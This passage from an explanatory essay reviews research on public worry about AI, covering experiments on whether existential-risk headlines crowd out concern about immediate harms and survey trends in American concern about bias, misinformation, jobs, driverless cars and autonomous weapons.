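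In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

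This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle whether distant risks take up money, researchers' careers or legislators' time, which are more limited than worry. A government office with ten staff cannot thoroughly examine both welfare algorithms and frontier models. Reading a few headlines is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

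### What people feared by 2026

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause, including ones involving self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, and bias in hiring and criminal justice. People gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and the privacy of their data. This suggests that the early cases were not the main source of public concern about AI in the United States before chatbots arrived.

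General unease about AI rose later. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37% of Americans said in 2021 that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 38% said so in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The share reached 52% in August 2023 and was 50% in 2025. The timing suggests that chatbots and the publicity around them contributed more to the rise than any of the earlier cases, though the surveys began too late to show whether concern also rose in 2016 or 2018.

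Many Americans still worry about bias in AI, but more worry about inaccurate information. In a Pew survey of August 2024, 66% were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 57% about people becoming less connected to one another, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. The last three figures are too close to rank with confidence. AI experts, surveyed separately, were as likely as the public to be this concerned about bias, but less than half as likely to be this concerned about job losses.

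The 2026 surveys on cars and weapons each covered only one subject, so their percentages can't be compared directly. In the United States, 71% of people would be uncomfortable in a driverless taxi, but they may not consider such taxis a serious danger to society. On the available evidence, most people probably worry more about false information, lost privacy and lost jobs than about any of the three older subjects. Self-driving cars now raise concerns about jobs too. Autonomous weapons remain the military use of AI that people accept least, even in countries whose governments are helping to develop them.
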